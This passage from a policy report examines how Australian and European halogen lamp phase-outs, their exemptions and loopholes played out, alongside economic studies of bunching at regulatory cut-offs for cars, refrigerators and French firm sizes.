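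Price is the obvious reason people kept buying halogens. A halogen cost about $3 and an LED about $7. Lower electricity bills usually made up the difference within a year, but few shoppers work that out, and in a 2016 survey 41 per cent of halogen users said they replaced like with like. In 2015 an International Energy Agency programme found that phase-outs in other countries had also cut sales of incandescents but raised average efficacy less than governments expected, because buyers moved to halogens. Australia had still done better than every other country in the review except South Korea.

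The department also estimated that the average household was using 34 per cent less energy for lighting than in 2009. Halogens alone can't account for that, because even a home that replaced all its incandescents with halogens of the same brightness would have saved only a little over 20 per cent. CFLs and LEDs must have produced much of the saving, unless people used less light. State governments subsidised some of the replacements, and more than 30 per cent of households in Victoria took part in a scheme to replace downlights. The 2009 rule was therefore only one cause of the 34 per cent fall.

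### The comparison with New Zealand

New Zealand runs its appliance standards jointly with Australia but has never phased out incandescent lamps. Its households cut their lighting energy by 14 per cent over roughly the same period. Australia's cut was 20 percentage points larger, but the phase-out may not account for all of that difference.

The lamp counts don't support that. In New Zealand homes, incandescents fell from 60 per cent of lamps in 2009 to 31 per cent in 2015, while halogens rose from 8 to 17 per cent. Together the two types fell by 20 percentage points, from 68 to 48 per cent. In Australia, incandescents and both kinds of halogen fell by 13 points, from 58 to 45 per cent. New Zealand homes moved away from these lamps faster over those six years without a phase-out, although they started with a higher share of them.

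The 2024 market update compares the two countries' imports over a longer period, from 2002 to 2022. Incandescents and halogens always made up a smaller share of lamp imports in Australia, and the gap widened in 2007, when Turnbull made his announcement. After about 2008, the share followed much the same path in both countries. This suggests that Australian policy produced a one-off gain, and that better and cheaper alternatives caused most of the later decline in both countries.

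However, the import curves can show only whether people gave up filament lamps, not whether the 2009 rule pushed them into halogens, because the curves add incandescents and halogens together. They would not have moved if every Australian had swapped incandescents for halogens, a switch that the home audits suggest was common.

In New Zealand's audits, halogens roughly doubled their share while incandescents were still on sale, so some of that switch may have happened without a phase-out. But the New Zealand figure combines mains and low-voltage halogens, and in Australia their combined share fell from 35 to 32 per cent. New Zealand also had its own policies, setting standards for CFLs in 2012 and running a campaign for efficient bulbs until 2016. The comparison is a useful check on claims that the Australian phase-out had a large effect, but it can't give a reliable estimate of that effect.

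### Retailers left before the rule arrived

Halogens began to disappear from Australian supermarkets long before October 2025. Newspapers reported in May 2018 that the lamps could be gone within two years, and supermarket sales dropped sharply from 2019. By 2022, hardware stores accounted for most of the remaining halogen sales. The consultants think some importers and retailers stopped stocking halogens because they expected the rule to take effect on time. The check tests also contributed to the decline. The average supermarket price of an LED lamp had hardly changed since 2017, so cheaper LEDs do not explain the decline, at least in those years.

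In March 2018 eleven suppliers held 199 registrations for mains halogens. Only 13 were left for the 2024 determination to cancel, so most of the others had presumably lapsed or ended when the lamps were withdrawn. In the first phase-out, imports of incandescents had likewise started to fall in 2007, two years before the import ban.

A retailer that expects a ban has a reason to run down its stock early, and no redesigned halogen was coming to replace the old ones. Lighting trade bodies in both countries had told the department that they expected no more research on halogens, because the industry was investing in LEDs.

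The early exit makes it hard to work out how much energy the five-year delay wasted. The department's 2018 forecasts imply that a halogen phase-out starting in 2020 would save about 7,500 gigawatt-hours by 2030. Australia lost some of those savings by waiting but still got some, because the exit happened in anticipation of the rule. For the same reason, the consultants warn that a fresh estimate of the rule's benefits would be misleading.

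### The floor since October 2025

For mains-voltage lamps, the new minimum is

minimum efficacy = 1 / (0.24/√L + 0.0103)

The requirement can be rewritten as a maximum power of 0.24√L + 0.0103L watts for a lamp that emits L lumens. At 700 lumens the limit is 13.6 watts, while a typical halogen draws 50.

The old minimum for halogens required a 46-watt lamp, such as Osram's Classic A ECO, to give at least about 610 lumens. The new one would require about 3,160, roughly five times as much. No small change to the lamp, such as adjusting the filament, will make it comply, so its maker has to switch to another technology, find an exemption, or leave the market. By contrast, a developer whose AI model is 10 per cent over a compute limit can trim it.

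### What the 10-watt exemption covers

The exemption for low-power decorative lamps is older than the new floor, but it used to be wider. Energy Rating's *Improving the energy efficiency of light bulbs* (2024) announced that the limit would fall from 25 watts or less to under 10 watts. A lamp now qualifies if it meets all four of these conditions:

- its rated voltage is above 140 volts, which in practice means that it runs on mains electricity
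- its cap is one of seven listed screw and bayonet types, which include the ordinary household sizes
- its shape is round, candle, pigmy, tubular or globe, or it is a pilot lamp (a small indicator light)
- its rated power is less than 10 watts.

A lamp rated at exactly 10 watts therefore does not qualify for the exemption, and a company replacing a 15-watt decorative halogen would need to reduce the wattage to about 9. The list does not include ordinary pear-shaped lamps or spotlights. Only the listed features determine whether a lamp counts as "decorative", so printing the word on the box does not help it qualify.

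The new exemption is broader in one respect, because halogens below 10 watts can also qualify. The old 25-watt exemption covered only incandescents without halogen gas, since mains halogens had to meet their own minimum efficiency standard at any wattage.

The 10-watt limit may also be slightly loose. For lamps that the determination covers, the power on the packet can be up to 10 per cent below the measured value, rounded to the nearest watt. If the regulator allowed exempt lamps the same tolerance, a lamp that drew 10.5 watts could be sold as a 9-watt lamp, though the extra power would hardly change what it could be used for.

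### Is a 9-watt filament lamp worth making?

At the 14 lm/W of a typical full-sized halogen, a 9-watt lamp would give 126 lumens. Real lamps of that size would probably give less, since small filaments tend to be less efficient. A 9-watt lamp that just met the old standard formula would give about 70 lumens, a tenth of the light of an old 60-watt bulb.

Lighting a room this way would take six to ten of these lamps, drawing 54 to 90 watts in all. If each cost $3, like an ordinary halogen, the set would cost $18 to $30. One $7 LED drawing about 8 watts does the same job, so the buyer would pay more for the lamps and several times more for the electricity.

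The old 25-watt limit was much easier to exploit. At 11 lm/W, a 25-watt incandescent bulb gives about 275 lumens, so three in one fitting outshine a 60-watt bulb. Lowering the limit to 10 watts removed most of the exemption's usefulness for lighting rooms with filament bulbs.

That leaves lamps that people buy mainly to look at. A maker of 15-watt decorative lamps could bring out a 9-watt version that gave at least 40 per cent less light, and some customers might not mind. A little redesign to get under the limit is plausible, though the maker would be spending money on a technology the industry has stopped developing. A maker that already sold a 7-watt lamp could simply keep selling it.

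Even if it happened, little electricity would be wasted. A 9-watt lamp that is on for 1.6 hours a day, the department's figure for an average lamp, uses about 5.3 kilowatt-hours a year. An average LED giving 126 lumens would use about 0.9. The difference is 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, out of the roughly 700 that an Australian household used for lighting when the department made its estimate. Sixteen such lamps would waste about a tenth of that total.

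The official register can't show whether makers have designed lamps to fall just under 10 watts, because suppliers don't have to register exempt lamps. The import figures in the market update can't show it either, because they are broken down by technology, not wattage. A researcher would have to compare shop catalogues from before and after the rule, and would still need to separate new 9-watt lamps from small ones that had been on sale for years.

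### The other exemptions

During consultation on the draft rule, someone pointed out that sellers might escape the requirements for low-voltage lamps by claiming that their products ran on 12-volt direct current. A filament glows on either direct or alternating current, so a supplier could have used this gap just by changing the label. Officials changed the text to cover both, according to *Proposed Lighting Regulations*, the response to the consultation by the Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water.

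The new rule covers low-voltage lamps rated between 11 and 13 volts, so a 24-volt lamp is still outside it. This gap is less useful because the converters in most home lighting systems supply about 12 volts, and a 24-volt lamp would be very dim at that voltage.

Twelve-volt halogens can be sold without a loophole because they have to meet only the old standard formula. It requires 14.3 lm/W at 700 lumens, and low-voltage halogens typically achieve between 14 and 25. Officials left them on sale because some households would have had to pay for new converters or dimmers before they could use LEDs. These lamps filled 15 per cent of sockets in the 2016 audit, a far larger share than products under 10 watts are likely to reach, although LEDs were already replacing them quickly.

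Australia has removed the exemption for rough-use lamps, which have reinforced filaments to withstand vibration. A lamp had qualified if it was not intended for general lighting and was clearly labelled that way on its packaging, but customers could still use it to light a room at home. The Department of the Environment and Energy argued that LEDs withstand vibration better, so people who needed rough-use lamps no longer needed filaments. It did not cite abuse of the exemption as a reason for removing it. Lighting Council Australia, the industry's trade association, also listed the removal in its notice on the phase-out.

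Officials kept the exemption for heat lamps but rewrote it. The 2016 rule simply exempted "infra-red heat lamps". To qualify now, a lamp must be designed solely for heating, have one type of screw cap, come in one of three reflector shapes and be rated at 50, 100 or 150 watts. Its light must also be either very orange, with a colour temperature below 2,500 kelvin, or visibly tinted. An ordinary household halogen gives a whiter light, so a maker who wanted to pass off a room light as a heat lamp would have to spoil its light. Oven lamps must now survive at least 200 hours in a 250 °C oven. Both definitions follow Slemrod's advice to draw the line tightly around the product that deserves the exemption.

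The rule applies only to lamps with listed caps, so two other kinds of mains halogen, R7s and G9, fall outside it. R7s lamps are the thin tubes in older floodlights. The department wanted to exclude them because LED replacements were too bulky or too dim, and because people used these floodlights only occasionally, such as at backyard barbecues. G9 lamps are small two-pin capsules. The department had proposed to phase them out, subject to a check that bright enough LED versions were available, but the final list omits them.

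Neither lamp fits an ordinary household socket, so few people will switch to them just to keep a halogen in an old fitting. But a company that makes light fittings could build a new lamp or chandelier around G9 sockets, and the determination would not limit the power or efficacy of the halogen capsules inside.

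## The European record: clear halogen lamps, spotlights and exempt types

The European Union began phasing out inefficient household lamps in September 2009, but eco-halogens in clear glass stayed legal for another nine years. Makers rated some of them within 1 per cent of the legal limit, which looks like bunching, but officials had chosen that limit partly because they wanted factories to make these lamps. It was also the boundary of a class on the EU's existing energy label. The exemption for special purpose lamps was easier to abuse, since a lamp could qualify through the wording on its box.

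### A limit that depended on the glass

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 244/2009* (2009) covered household lamps that shine all around and give between 60 and 12,000 lumens. It capped the power a lamp could draw for the light it gave. Frosted lamps and CFLs faced the limit that Australia later adopted for mains-voltage lamps, 0.24√Φ + 0.0103Φ watts for a light output of Φ lumens. For clear lamps, which have transparent glass and a visible filament, the limit was much looser:

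maximum power = 0.8 × (0.88√Φ + 0.049Φ)

At 700 lumens, a frosted lamp could draw up to 13.6 watts and a clear one up to 46.1. No ordinary filament lamp could meet the frosted limit, so the rules immediately excluded frosted incandescents and halogens. They allowed more time for clear lamps, starting with restrictions on the brightest.

| From September | Change for clear lamps | Limit at 700 lumens |
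| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Limit applies above 950 lumens (old 100-watt bulbs) | 63.3 W |
| 2010 | Limit applies above 725 lumens (75-watt bulbs) | 63.3 W |
| 2011 | Limit applies above 450 lumens (60-watt bulbs) | 46.1 W |
| 2012 | Limit applies to all clear lamps covered | 46.1 W |
| 2013 | Lamps must last 2,000 hours, up from 1,000 | 46.1 W |
| 2016, later moved to 2018 | Factor of 0.8 falls to 0.6 | 34.5 W |

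Until the stricter limit applied to them, dimmer clear lamps had to meet a temporary limit with a factor of 1.1, which a reasonably good incandescent could meet.

The European Commission's *Full Impact Assessment* (2009) explains why clear lamps got easier treatment. CFLs give diffuse light, so they can't make a crystal chandelier sparkle, and many don't work with dimmers. The Commission also had advice that ultraviolet and blue light from bare CFLs could worsen the symptoms of about 250,000 people with light-sensitive conditions. It thought clear halogens would be enough for all these buyers, and anyone who only wanted diffuse light could use a CFL.

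Manufacturers could easily avoid the stricter limit by leaving off the frosting. A 630-lumen halogen could draw up to 12.5 watts in frosted glass and 42.4 watts in clear glass. In the notch model, k was low for any buyer who didn't mind a visible filament. There could have been many such buyers, since the average home in 2007 had 7.9 frosted incandescents and only 2.4 clear ones. The Commission's forecasts assumed that CFLs would replace frosted bulbs, but the rule let people buy clear halogens instead.

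### Two eco-halogens at the limit

Makers sold one eco-halogen rated at 42 watts and 630 lumens, and another rated at 28 watts and 370 lumens. The formula gives these results:

| Declared rating | Maximum power | Margin | Fewest lumens that would pass at that wattage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 W, 630 lm | 42.4 W | 0.9% | 624 |
| 28 W, 370 lm | 28.05 W | 0.2% | 370 |

If makers round light output to the nearest ten lumens, each lamp has the lowest rating at which its wattage is legal. Two lamps are a small sample, but chance seems unlikely to explain both ratings.

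The lamps may not have matched their ratings exactly. Inspectors had to test at least 20 lamps of a model, and the model passed if the average was within 10 per cent of the limit or the declared value. The limit for a 600-lumen lamp was 40.8 watts, but a maker whose 42-watt lamp gave 600 lumens could have declared 630 and passed, which would have been much cheaper than changing the filament. The tolerance also raised the effective limit at 700 lumens to about 50.7 watts, close to the 51 watts that Australia allowed.

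The regulation did restrict what makers could claim. From September 2010, a halogen sold as the equal of a 60-watt bulb had to give 702 lumens. Makers could sell the 42-watt, 630-lumen lamp as the equal of only a 55-watt bulb, and the 370-lumen lamp as the equal of a 37-watt one, so each used about 24 per cent less electricity than a bulb giving the same light. Replacing a 60-watt bulb with the 42-watt halogen would cut electricity use by 30 per cent, but also give about 10 per cent less light. Makers could also no longer call these halogens "energy saving lamps", because the Commission reserved that term for lamps that met the frosted limit.

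### Whether the lamp or the limit came first

Eco-halogens were already on sale when the European Commission wrote the rule. The Commission described them as a recent technology that used xenon gas to cut power use to about 25 per cent below that of an incandescent bulb giving the same light. Manufacturers marketed them as energy savers but made few of them in Europe.

The limit also predated the rule. Under a 1998 directive, lamps already carried an energy label with classes from A to G. A factor of 0.8 marks the bottom of class C, and factors of 0.6 and 1.1 mark the bottom of classes B and E. A maker who wanted a C label therefore had a reason to reach 0.8 before anyone proposed a ban.

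The technology also brings a lamp close to that point without special effort. An incandescent at the bottom of class E has a factor of 1.1, and a lamp that uses 25 per cent less power has a factor of about 0.83. A small improvement, or a slightly generous lumen rating, would then be enough to reach that point.

The Commission kept class C halogens legal for several years because it wanted industry to mass-produce them rather than skip straight to class B lamps, which didn't yet fit every light fitting or come in every brightness. Factories could convert incandescent production lines to make halogens, whereas most CFLs came from Asia. Osram was already converting its plant at Molsheim in France, which had been making 450 million incandescent lamps a year.

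Most likely, makers had designed eco-halogens to reach class C on the label and the Commission then built the ban around that class, so the lamps' position at the limit is poor evidence that makers were dodging the ban. Recital 15, one of the numbered reasons at the start of the regulation, seems to suggest otherwise, because it justifies the stages as giving manufacturers time "to re-design products". But the impact assessment predicted little redesign of lamps and "mainly a shift of production". It put the normal redesign cycle for a lamp at ten years, and the first four stages took only three.

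The European Lamp Companies Federation, whose seven members made 95 per cent of Europe's lamps, pressed for a looser rule that would keep class C halogens on sale in both clear and frosted glass. It warned that the faster phase-out options could eliminate about 10,000 jobs, while the Commission expected job losses of at most 2,000 to 3,000. The Commission compared five options by how much electricity they would save in 2020, in terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours).

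| Lamps left on sale at the end of the phase-out | Forecast saving in 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| CFLs only | 86 TWh |
| CFLs and clear class B halogens | 51 TWh |
| As above, plus class C halogens with special sockets | 39 TWh |
| As above, plus clear eco-halogens | 33 TWh |
| As above, plus frosted class C halogens | 22 TWh |

The Commission chose the 39 TWh option, which allowed eco-halogens until 2016. This gave the federation a long transition for its lamps but not a permanent place in the market. Halogens were still part of the plan, since the forecast for 2020 was 10.2 per home with the rule and 7.6 without it. The chosen option was expected to save less than half as much energy as a CFL-only rule.

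The European Commission also amended the regulation to suit halogen lamps six months after adopting it, following evidence that they had trouble meeting its limit on one type of ultraviolet radiation.

### Why the last stage came two years late

The final stage required a much bigger change. At a factor of 0.6, the 630-lumen lamp could have drawn no more than 31.8 watts, about a quarter less than before.

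In 2009 there was one known way to do this. A halogen lamp with an infrared coating on its capsule used about 45 per cent less power than an incandescent, but the coating worked only at low voltage. A bulb for an ordinary socket therefore needed a transformer inside it, and heat from the filament interfered with the transformer. Only one company made such bulbs, although no patent stopped others from doing so, and it offered none brighter than a 60-watt incandescent.

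Other makers did not solve the problem in time. In *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1428* (2015), the European Commission concluded that manufacturers could not economically produce mains-voltage halogens that met the limit by September 2016. It moved the date to September 2018, by which time it expected better alternatives. The Commission's *New lightbulb rules will enable household energy savings* (2018) described the delay as a way to ensure enough affordable replacements were available.

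Makers could meet the 0.8 limit with a lamp they already knew how to build, and they sold lamps right at the line. The 0.6 limit required a new and awkward technology, so they kept selling the old lamp until the Commission stopped them. The notch model predicts this, since a product far from the line is too expensive to adjust. The delay also gave makers a reason not to invest in a better halogen, because without one they could sell the old lamp for two more years. The poor prospects of halogens against LEDs would have been reason enough, though.

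### What the phase-out was expected to save

The forecast saving of 39 TWh was a little under 30 per cent of the 135 TWh that these lamps would otherwise have used in 2020. At a consultation meeting in March 2008, Italy's delegation said it had tried to reproduce the Commission's figures and found that the estimates for the options with halogens could be off by 30 per cent either way. That margin would put the saving between 27 and 51 TWh.

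The energy saved depended heavily on what people bought to replace frosted bulbs. The Commission forecast that letting them switch to frosted halogens would save 11 TWh a year less than moving them to CFLs, partly because the halogen option also had a slower timetable. If many of them bought clear halogens instead of CFLs, the chosen option would have lost some of its saving in the same way.

In 2018 the European Commission, drawing on calculations from 2013, estimated that the final stage, the removal of ordinary mains halogens, would save 9.4 TWh a year. The 2009 forecasts imply only about 5.5 TWh for this stage. The estimate probably rose because the 2009 forecasts assumed a switch to better halogens, whereas by 2018 the replacement was an LED, often using less than a tenth of the power. The higher estimate for this stage does not show whether the regulation as a whole saved 39 TWh.

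The later figure also implies that the electricity savings lost to the two-year delay were at most roughly 19 TWh, at 9.4 TWh a year, and less if households were already switching to LEDs.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2020* (2019) mentions a saving of 41.9 TWh a year by 2030, but that figure covers lighting products in general, including the tubes and street lamps that the 2009 regulation left out. It therefore can't be used to check the original forecast of 39 TWh, though the two numbers are similar.

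### Spotlights under a separate rule

The 2009 regulation did not cover directional lamps, which it defined as those that send at least 80 per cent of their light into a cone of 120 degrees. A seller could in theory have escaped the limit by putting a reflector in an incandescent bulb.

The gap arose because European leaders had asked in 2007 for a proposal on incandescent bulbs by 2009. To meet that deadline, the Commission's consultants studied ordinary bulbs first and left spotlights for later. The final impact assessment gave this explanation after the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Board Opinion* (2008), an internal review of the draft, asked for the reason for the split. The European Commission (2012) was still planning the spotlight rule three years after the first regulation.

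That rule, Regulation 1194/2012, ended the supply of new mains-voltage halogen spotlights in September 2016. Ordinary mains halogens were due to be phased out in the same month, but the delay kept them on sale until 2018. So for two years spotlights, which had been exempt in 2009, faced a tougher rule than ordinary halogens. Low-voltage halogens remained legal, and the 2018 step also exempted the special types used in desk lamps and floodlights.

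There is little sign that sellers exploited the split. When the Commission revised both regulations in 2015, it tightened the definition of special purpose lamps but left the definition of directional lamps unchanged. This is only weak evidence, because by then spotlights had their own limits and the gap mattered less. But a spotlight is also a poor substitute for a bulb that lights a whole room, so a maker who changed a bulb enough to escape the rule would have made it less useful to most buyers.

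### Special purpose lamps and the Heatball

A seller could use the special purpose exemption without changing the lamp. Under the European Commission's original definition, a lamp qualified if its technical features made it unsuitable for lighting a room, or if the product information said it was unsuitable. The packaging had to state the lamp's purpose and warn against household use. The maker's technical file had to list the features, "if any", that suited the lamp to its purpose, so a lamp with none could still qualify.

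In its impact assessment, the European Commission observed that the United States had left an easy loophole by exempting many bulb shapes. At the 2008 meeting, the consultants warned that sellers might push coloured incandescents to keep their market share, as they said had happened in California. The chairman also worried about "soft tone" bulbs, which have only a slight tint. The final rule exempted coloured lamps only if their measured colour was well away from white.

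Regulators also resisted a wider exemption for dim bulbs. The lamp companies wanted to exempt all bulbs below 150 lumens and objected when the chairman suggested 100. The Commission set the cutoff at 60 lumens, about half the output of a 15-watt incandescent.

For special purpose lamps, the European Commission relied on a promise to review sales and check that people weren't using the lamps for ordinary lighting. After that review, it rewrote the definition in 2015 to reduce this use. To qualify, a lamp now had to have technical features that ordinary lighting doesn't need, such as the ability to work below –20 °C, and packaging on display had to list them.

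Under the new text, an incandescent lamp more than 60 millimetres long also no longer qualified just because it could withstand shocks or vibration, unless it was a traffic-signal lamp. A lamp of that length above 25 watts no longer qualified just because its seller claimed a feature also found in more efficient lamps, such as very good colour rendering or low ultraviolet emissions. Small bulbs, such as those in ovens and refrigerators, could stay under the length limit.

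Sellers had probably been offering "shock-resistant" bulbs as household lamps, since officials were unlikely to write such precise exclusions without examples in mind. The amendment gives no sales figures, so it is unclear how many bulbs were sold this way. The new definition took effect in early 2016, which left more than six years after the first stage to sell bulbs under the old one.

The best-known relabelling case was partly a protest. In 2010 Siegfried Rotthäuser, a mechanical engineer from Essen, Germany, and a partner began selling incandescent bulbs online as "Heatballs". They described each one as a small heater, which was physically accurate. A Heatball cost €1.69, of which 30 cents went to a rainforest project. The first 4,000 sold out within days and the sellers ordered 40,000 more, but customs officers at Cologne airport held the shipment that November.

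Even if every Heatball had ended up in a lamp socket, the total would have been tiny beside the roughly one billion incandescent bulbs sold in the EU in 2007. The case is a good example of creative compliance because the sellers openly relied on the exemption's literal wording. But customs officers acted on it years before the Commission changed the definition. Plain bulbs in boxes marked "for industrial use" are harder to catch than a joke that attracts the world's press, and a large number of them would have done more damage.

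### Halogens with their own sockets

The 2009 regulation also exempted G9 capsules and R7s tubes from its final stage, though they still had to meet the class C limit. The Commission wanted people to be able to find replacement lamps for their existing fittings. It also wanted to protect the makers of those fittings, many of them small Italian firms that would have needed new moulds. Australia later left the same two lamp types out of its rule.

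In the European Commission's comparison of options, this exemption accounted for 12 TWh a year, about twice as much as keeping clear eco-halogens would have. The Commission also expected the market it covered to grow even without the rule, with low-power mains halogens, mostly G9 capsules, rising from 0.6 per home in 2007 to 2.6 in 2020. So although the exemption was meant for old fittings, it gave designers a reason to keep producing new ones.

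The 2009 text allowed these lamps to stay on the market only "for a limited period of time", but it set no end date. The 2015 amendment required new fittings with replaceable lamps to work with lamps of class A+ or better, so that buyers would not be tied to halogens.

### One rule for all light sources

In September 2021 a single regulation replaced the separate rules for household bulbs, spotlights and professional lighting. The European Commission now uses one formula for all of them:

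maximum power = C × (L + Φ/(F × η)) × R

Here η is a target efficacy, usually 120 lm/W, and L is a fixed allowance, usually 1.5 watts. C and F adjust for spotlights and mains-voltage lamps, and R allows more power to lamps that show colours well. For an ordinary 700-lumen mains bulb with a colour-rendering score of 80 out of 100, the limit is about 7.9 watts. A halogen's almost perfect colour rendering raises its limit to about 9 watts, but it would need around 50 watts to produce the same amount of light.

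Under the formula, manufacturers gain less from changing a lamp's category. At 400 lumens, a mains spotlight may draw about 6.7 watts and an ordinary bulb 5.2, a difference of 28 per cent. Under the 2009 rule, a lamp with clear glass could draw more than three times as much power as one without it, and a lamp with a reflector had no power limit.

The regulation's "Circumvention" article came into force in December 2019, ahead of the other requirements. It bans products that can detect a test and change their behaviour to get a better result. It also bans software updates that worsen a product's energy use or other declared values, unless the user agrees. Neither ban would have affected the eco-halogens at the 0.8 limit or the shock-resistant bulbs, which performed the same in a laboratory as at home. The article covers cheating on the test, so makers are still free to design products that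 only just pass without cheating.

The easier limit for G9 capsules and two low-voltage types, G4 and GY6.35, ended on 1 September 2023, after a "limited period" of fourteen years. The maximum power for a 370-lumen G9 lamp then fell from about 32.5 watts to 5.6, which no halogen can meet.

R7s tubes still have a looser power limit if they give no more than 2,700 lumens. A halogen tube giving 2,700 lumens may draw about 143 watts, but just above that output the general formula applies and the maximum drops to about 29 watts. The maker of a 3,000-lumen tube therefore has a strong reason to sell a version that gives 10 per cent less light, a difference most people would hardly notice in a floodlight. Such a tube would be legal, and the circumvention article would not apply to it.

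## Market data from other products and firms that face cut-offs

The lamp records from Australia and Europe contain too little data to show how often makers aim for a limit. Governments hold thousands of measurements on cars, refrigerators, firms and banks, and economists have used them to count how many fall just on the favourable side of a cut-off. They usually find a cluster there, but for different reasons. American carmakers modified their cars, while many French firms seem to have changed only the number they reported on a tax form.

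### How economists measure bunching

Japan's fuel-economy standard sets targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. For cars sold from 2001 to 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre just below 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 at 1,520 kilograms. Adding weight helped a carmaker comply only if it moved the car into the next weight class.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for cars that had gained weight for this reason. They sorted models into 10-kilogram bins and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the steps. The curve estimates how many models each bin would hold without the steps. At 1,520 kilograms, it gives about 104 models over the eight years, but the actual count was about 389, an excess of about 285.

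Those extra cars must have come from other bins, presumably lighter ones, so a curve drawn through the lighter bins is too low. Ito and Sallee raised the curve until the total matched the real number of cars, and repeated the calculation until the result stopped changing. They estimated how far the cars had moved by assuming that each came from the step immediately below.

Economists need a further assumption to estimate the cost of compliance from the excess. In the notch model, the data give only the ratio of the compliance cost F to k, the sensitivity of profit to size, so economists must get a value for one of them from another source.

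A preference for round numbers can't explain the Japanese clusters, because the steps were at irregular weights such as 1,520 and 1,770 kilograms. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved too, which is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets.

Sometimes several rules use the same cut-off. From 2009, Japan also paid buyers a subsidy of about $1,000 for each car that beat the new fuel-economy target for its weight, so the later clusters can't be attributed to either policy alone.

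Bunching at a cut-off may also come from false reporting. Slemrod found in 1985 that American taxpayers bunched within the narrow brackets of the printed tax tables, and he interpreted this as a sign of evasion.

### Cars that just clear the line

The United States taxes cars with poor fuel economy. Since 1991 the Gas Guzzler Tax has been $1,000 for a car rated just below 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg), increasing in steps to $7,700 as the rating falls. The tax on a car rated at 14.4 mpg is $900 higher than on one rated at 14.5.

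Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, counted 150 taxed models from 1991 to 2009 with ratings just above a tax line and 99 just below one. If the two sides were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. They ruled out the general shape of the distribution as an explanation, and found no such pattern among untaxed cars or among light trucks, which are exempt.

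The cluster was larger at 22.5 mpg, where the tax ends. Of the models within 1 mpg of that line, 82 per cent were above it, against a predicted 57 per cent. If all the extra models came from just below the line, the tax moved 25 of every 100 models in the range, or about 58 per cent of those that would otherwise have paid. (Sallee and Slemrod put the share at over two thirds of all models near the line, which these two percentages don't support.)

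Most of this was probably real engineering. Repeating the test until the car passed would not have helped much, because makers had to report every valid test and the regulator averaged them. But late in development, when the test result was nearly known, a maker could still fit lighter parts, use low-friction lubricants or smooth the underside of the body. Sallee and Slemrod assume that each of these changes added less than 1 mpg.

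Some cars with manual gearboxes have a device that forces the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds, reportedly to reduce the tax. The device helped more in the test than on the road, and owners can buy kits that sellers say will disable it.

Some makers may have avoided the tax altogether by changing the type of vehicle. Around 1985, when the tax reached cars rated at 20 mpg, the market share of cars between 20 and 22.5 mpg fell steeply, and the share of light trucks in the same range jumped. Sallee had argued in earlier work that makers were designing vehicles to count as trucks. Buyers' growing taste for sport-utility vehicles may explain part of the shift. But if Sallee is right, these redesigns did more damage than the tweaks, because a vehicle that counted as a truck escaped the tax without using less fuel.

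Canada provides a cleaner test of cause. In March 2007, its government introduced taxes and rebates that also changed in steps, surprising carmakers who had already designed that year's models. Sallee and Slemrod compared the 2007 and 2008 versions of each car. Of the models that were just short of a better bracket in 2007 and had a different rating in 2008, 26 ended up at or barely past the line and only 3 ended up barely short of it.

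In Japan the response worked against the policy. Ito and Sallee estimate that about 10 per cent of models gained weight, on average 110 kilograms, to reach a step. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people on the road. They put the cost of the added danger at roughly $1 billion a year, or about 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

The 10 per cent estimate is more reliable than the 110 kilogram one. The share of cars comes almost directly from the data, but the average weight gain depends on what the extra cars would otherwise have weighed. If they had all come evenly from the step below, the average gain would necessarily be half the width of that step, which usually works out to 125 kilograms under the old schedule.

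Very small cars are a useful comparison because their fuel-economy target hardly changes with weight. Most of those that qualified for the 2009 subsidy became more fuel-efficient and slightly lighter, while most of the larger cars that qualified became more fuel-efficient but heavier. Since both groups qualified for the same subsidy, the difference suggests that the steps in the target caused the extra weight, although small cars also have different buyers.

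### Refrigerators built for a label

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for efficient products. A refrigerator qualifies if it uses a set percentage less electricity than the federal maximum for its size and type. The Environmental Protection Agency raised that percentage from 10 to 15 in January 2004 and to 20 in April 2008.

Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, compared the refrigerator models on sale from 2003 to 2011 with the federal maximum and the Energy Star line. Models clustered at both limits, and few were much more efficient than the label required. When the agency announced a stricter line, usually a year ahead, makers brought out models to meet it within that year. At one large retailer, 1,193 of the 2,752 models on sale in 2008 lost the label that April.

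Makers here changed the product itself, and in the direction the agency wanted. Models that met the 20 per cent line used an average of 504 kilowatt-hours a year, against 615 for those that never qualified, even though the efficient ones were slightly larger. The market became more efficient with each new line, although makers improved their models only as far as the line required.

Labelled refrigerators sold for 1 to 6 per cent more than comparable ones, which gave makers a reason to meet the label's requirement. But the label may also have discouraged them from exceeding it. Houde argues that some buyers check only whether a product has the label, so a maker earns little extra by making it more efficient than the label requires. Makers may also hold back better designs so that the agency doesn't tighten the requirement.

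Some of the reported savings were not real. For most of the programme's history, makers certified their own products by sending the agency a list. In 2010 a few refrigerators lost the label because a faulty test procedure had understated their electricity use. The agency began to require independent testing for some products that year, after government auditors found its checks too lenient.

### The French firms with 49 employees

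A French firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and file more reports. In the tax records, many more firms have 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this pattern to estimate what the rules cost.

They reasoned that without the rules, the number of firms should fall steadily with size, along a curve known as a power law. The actual numbers bulge just below 50 employees, dip just above 50, and then follow a lower curve. The bulge and dip reflect firms that stayed small, while the lower curve reflects larger firms that employ fewer people because each employee costs more.

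They estimated from these departures that the rules act like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour for firms above the line. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of national income, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

The tax estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how quickly a firm becomes less productive as it grows. Across the values that Garicano and colleagues tried, the tax equivalent ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent. We can't tell from firm sizes alone whether a small bulge means that the rules cost firms little or that staying small costs them a lot.

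A more serious problem is that the headcounts came from tax returns, on which employers report their own numbers. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, which list every employee and in which employers face heavy fines for errors. They used the same definition of headcount as the tax form, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

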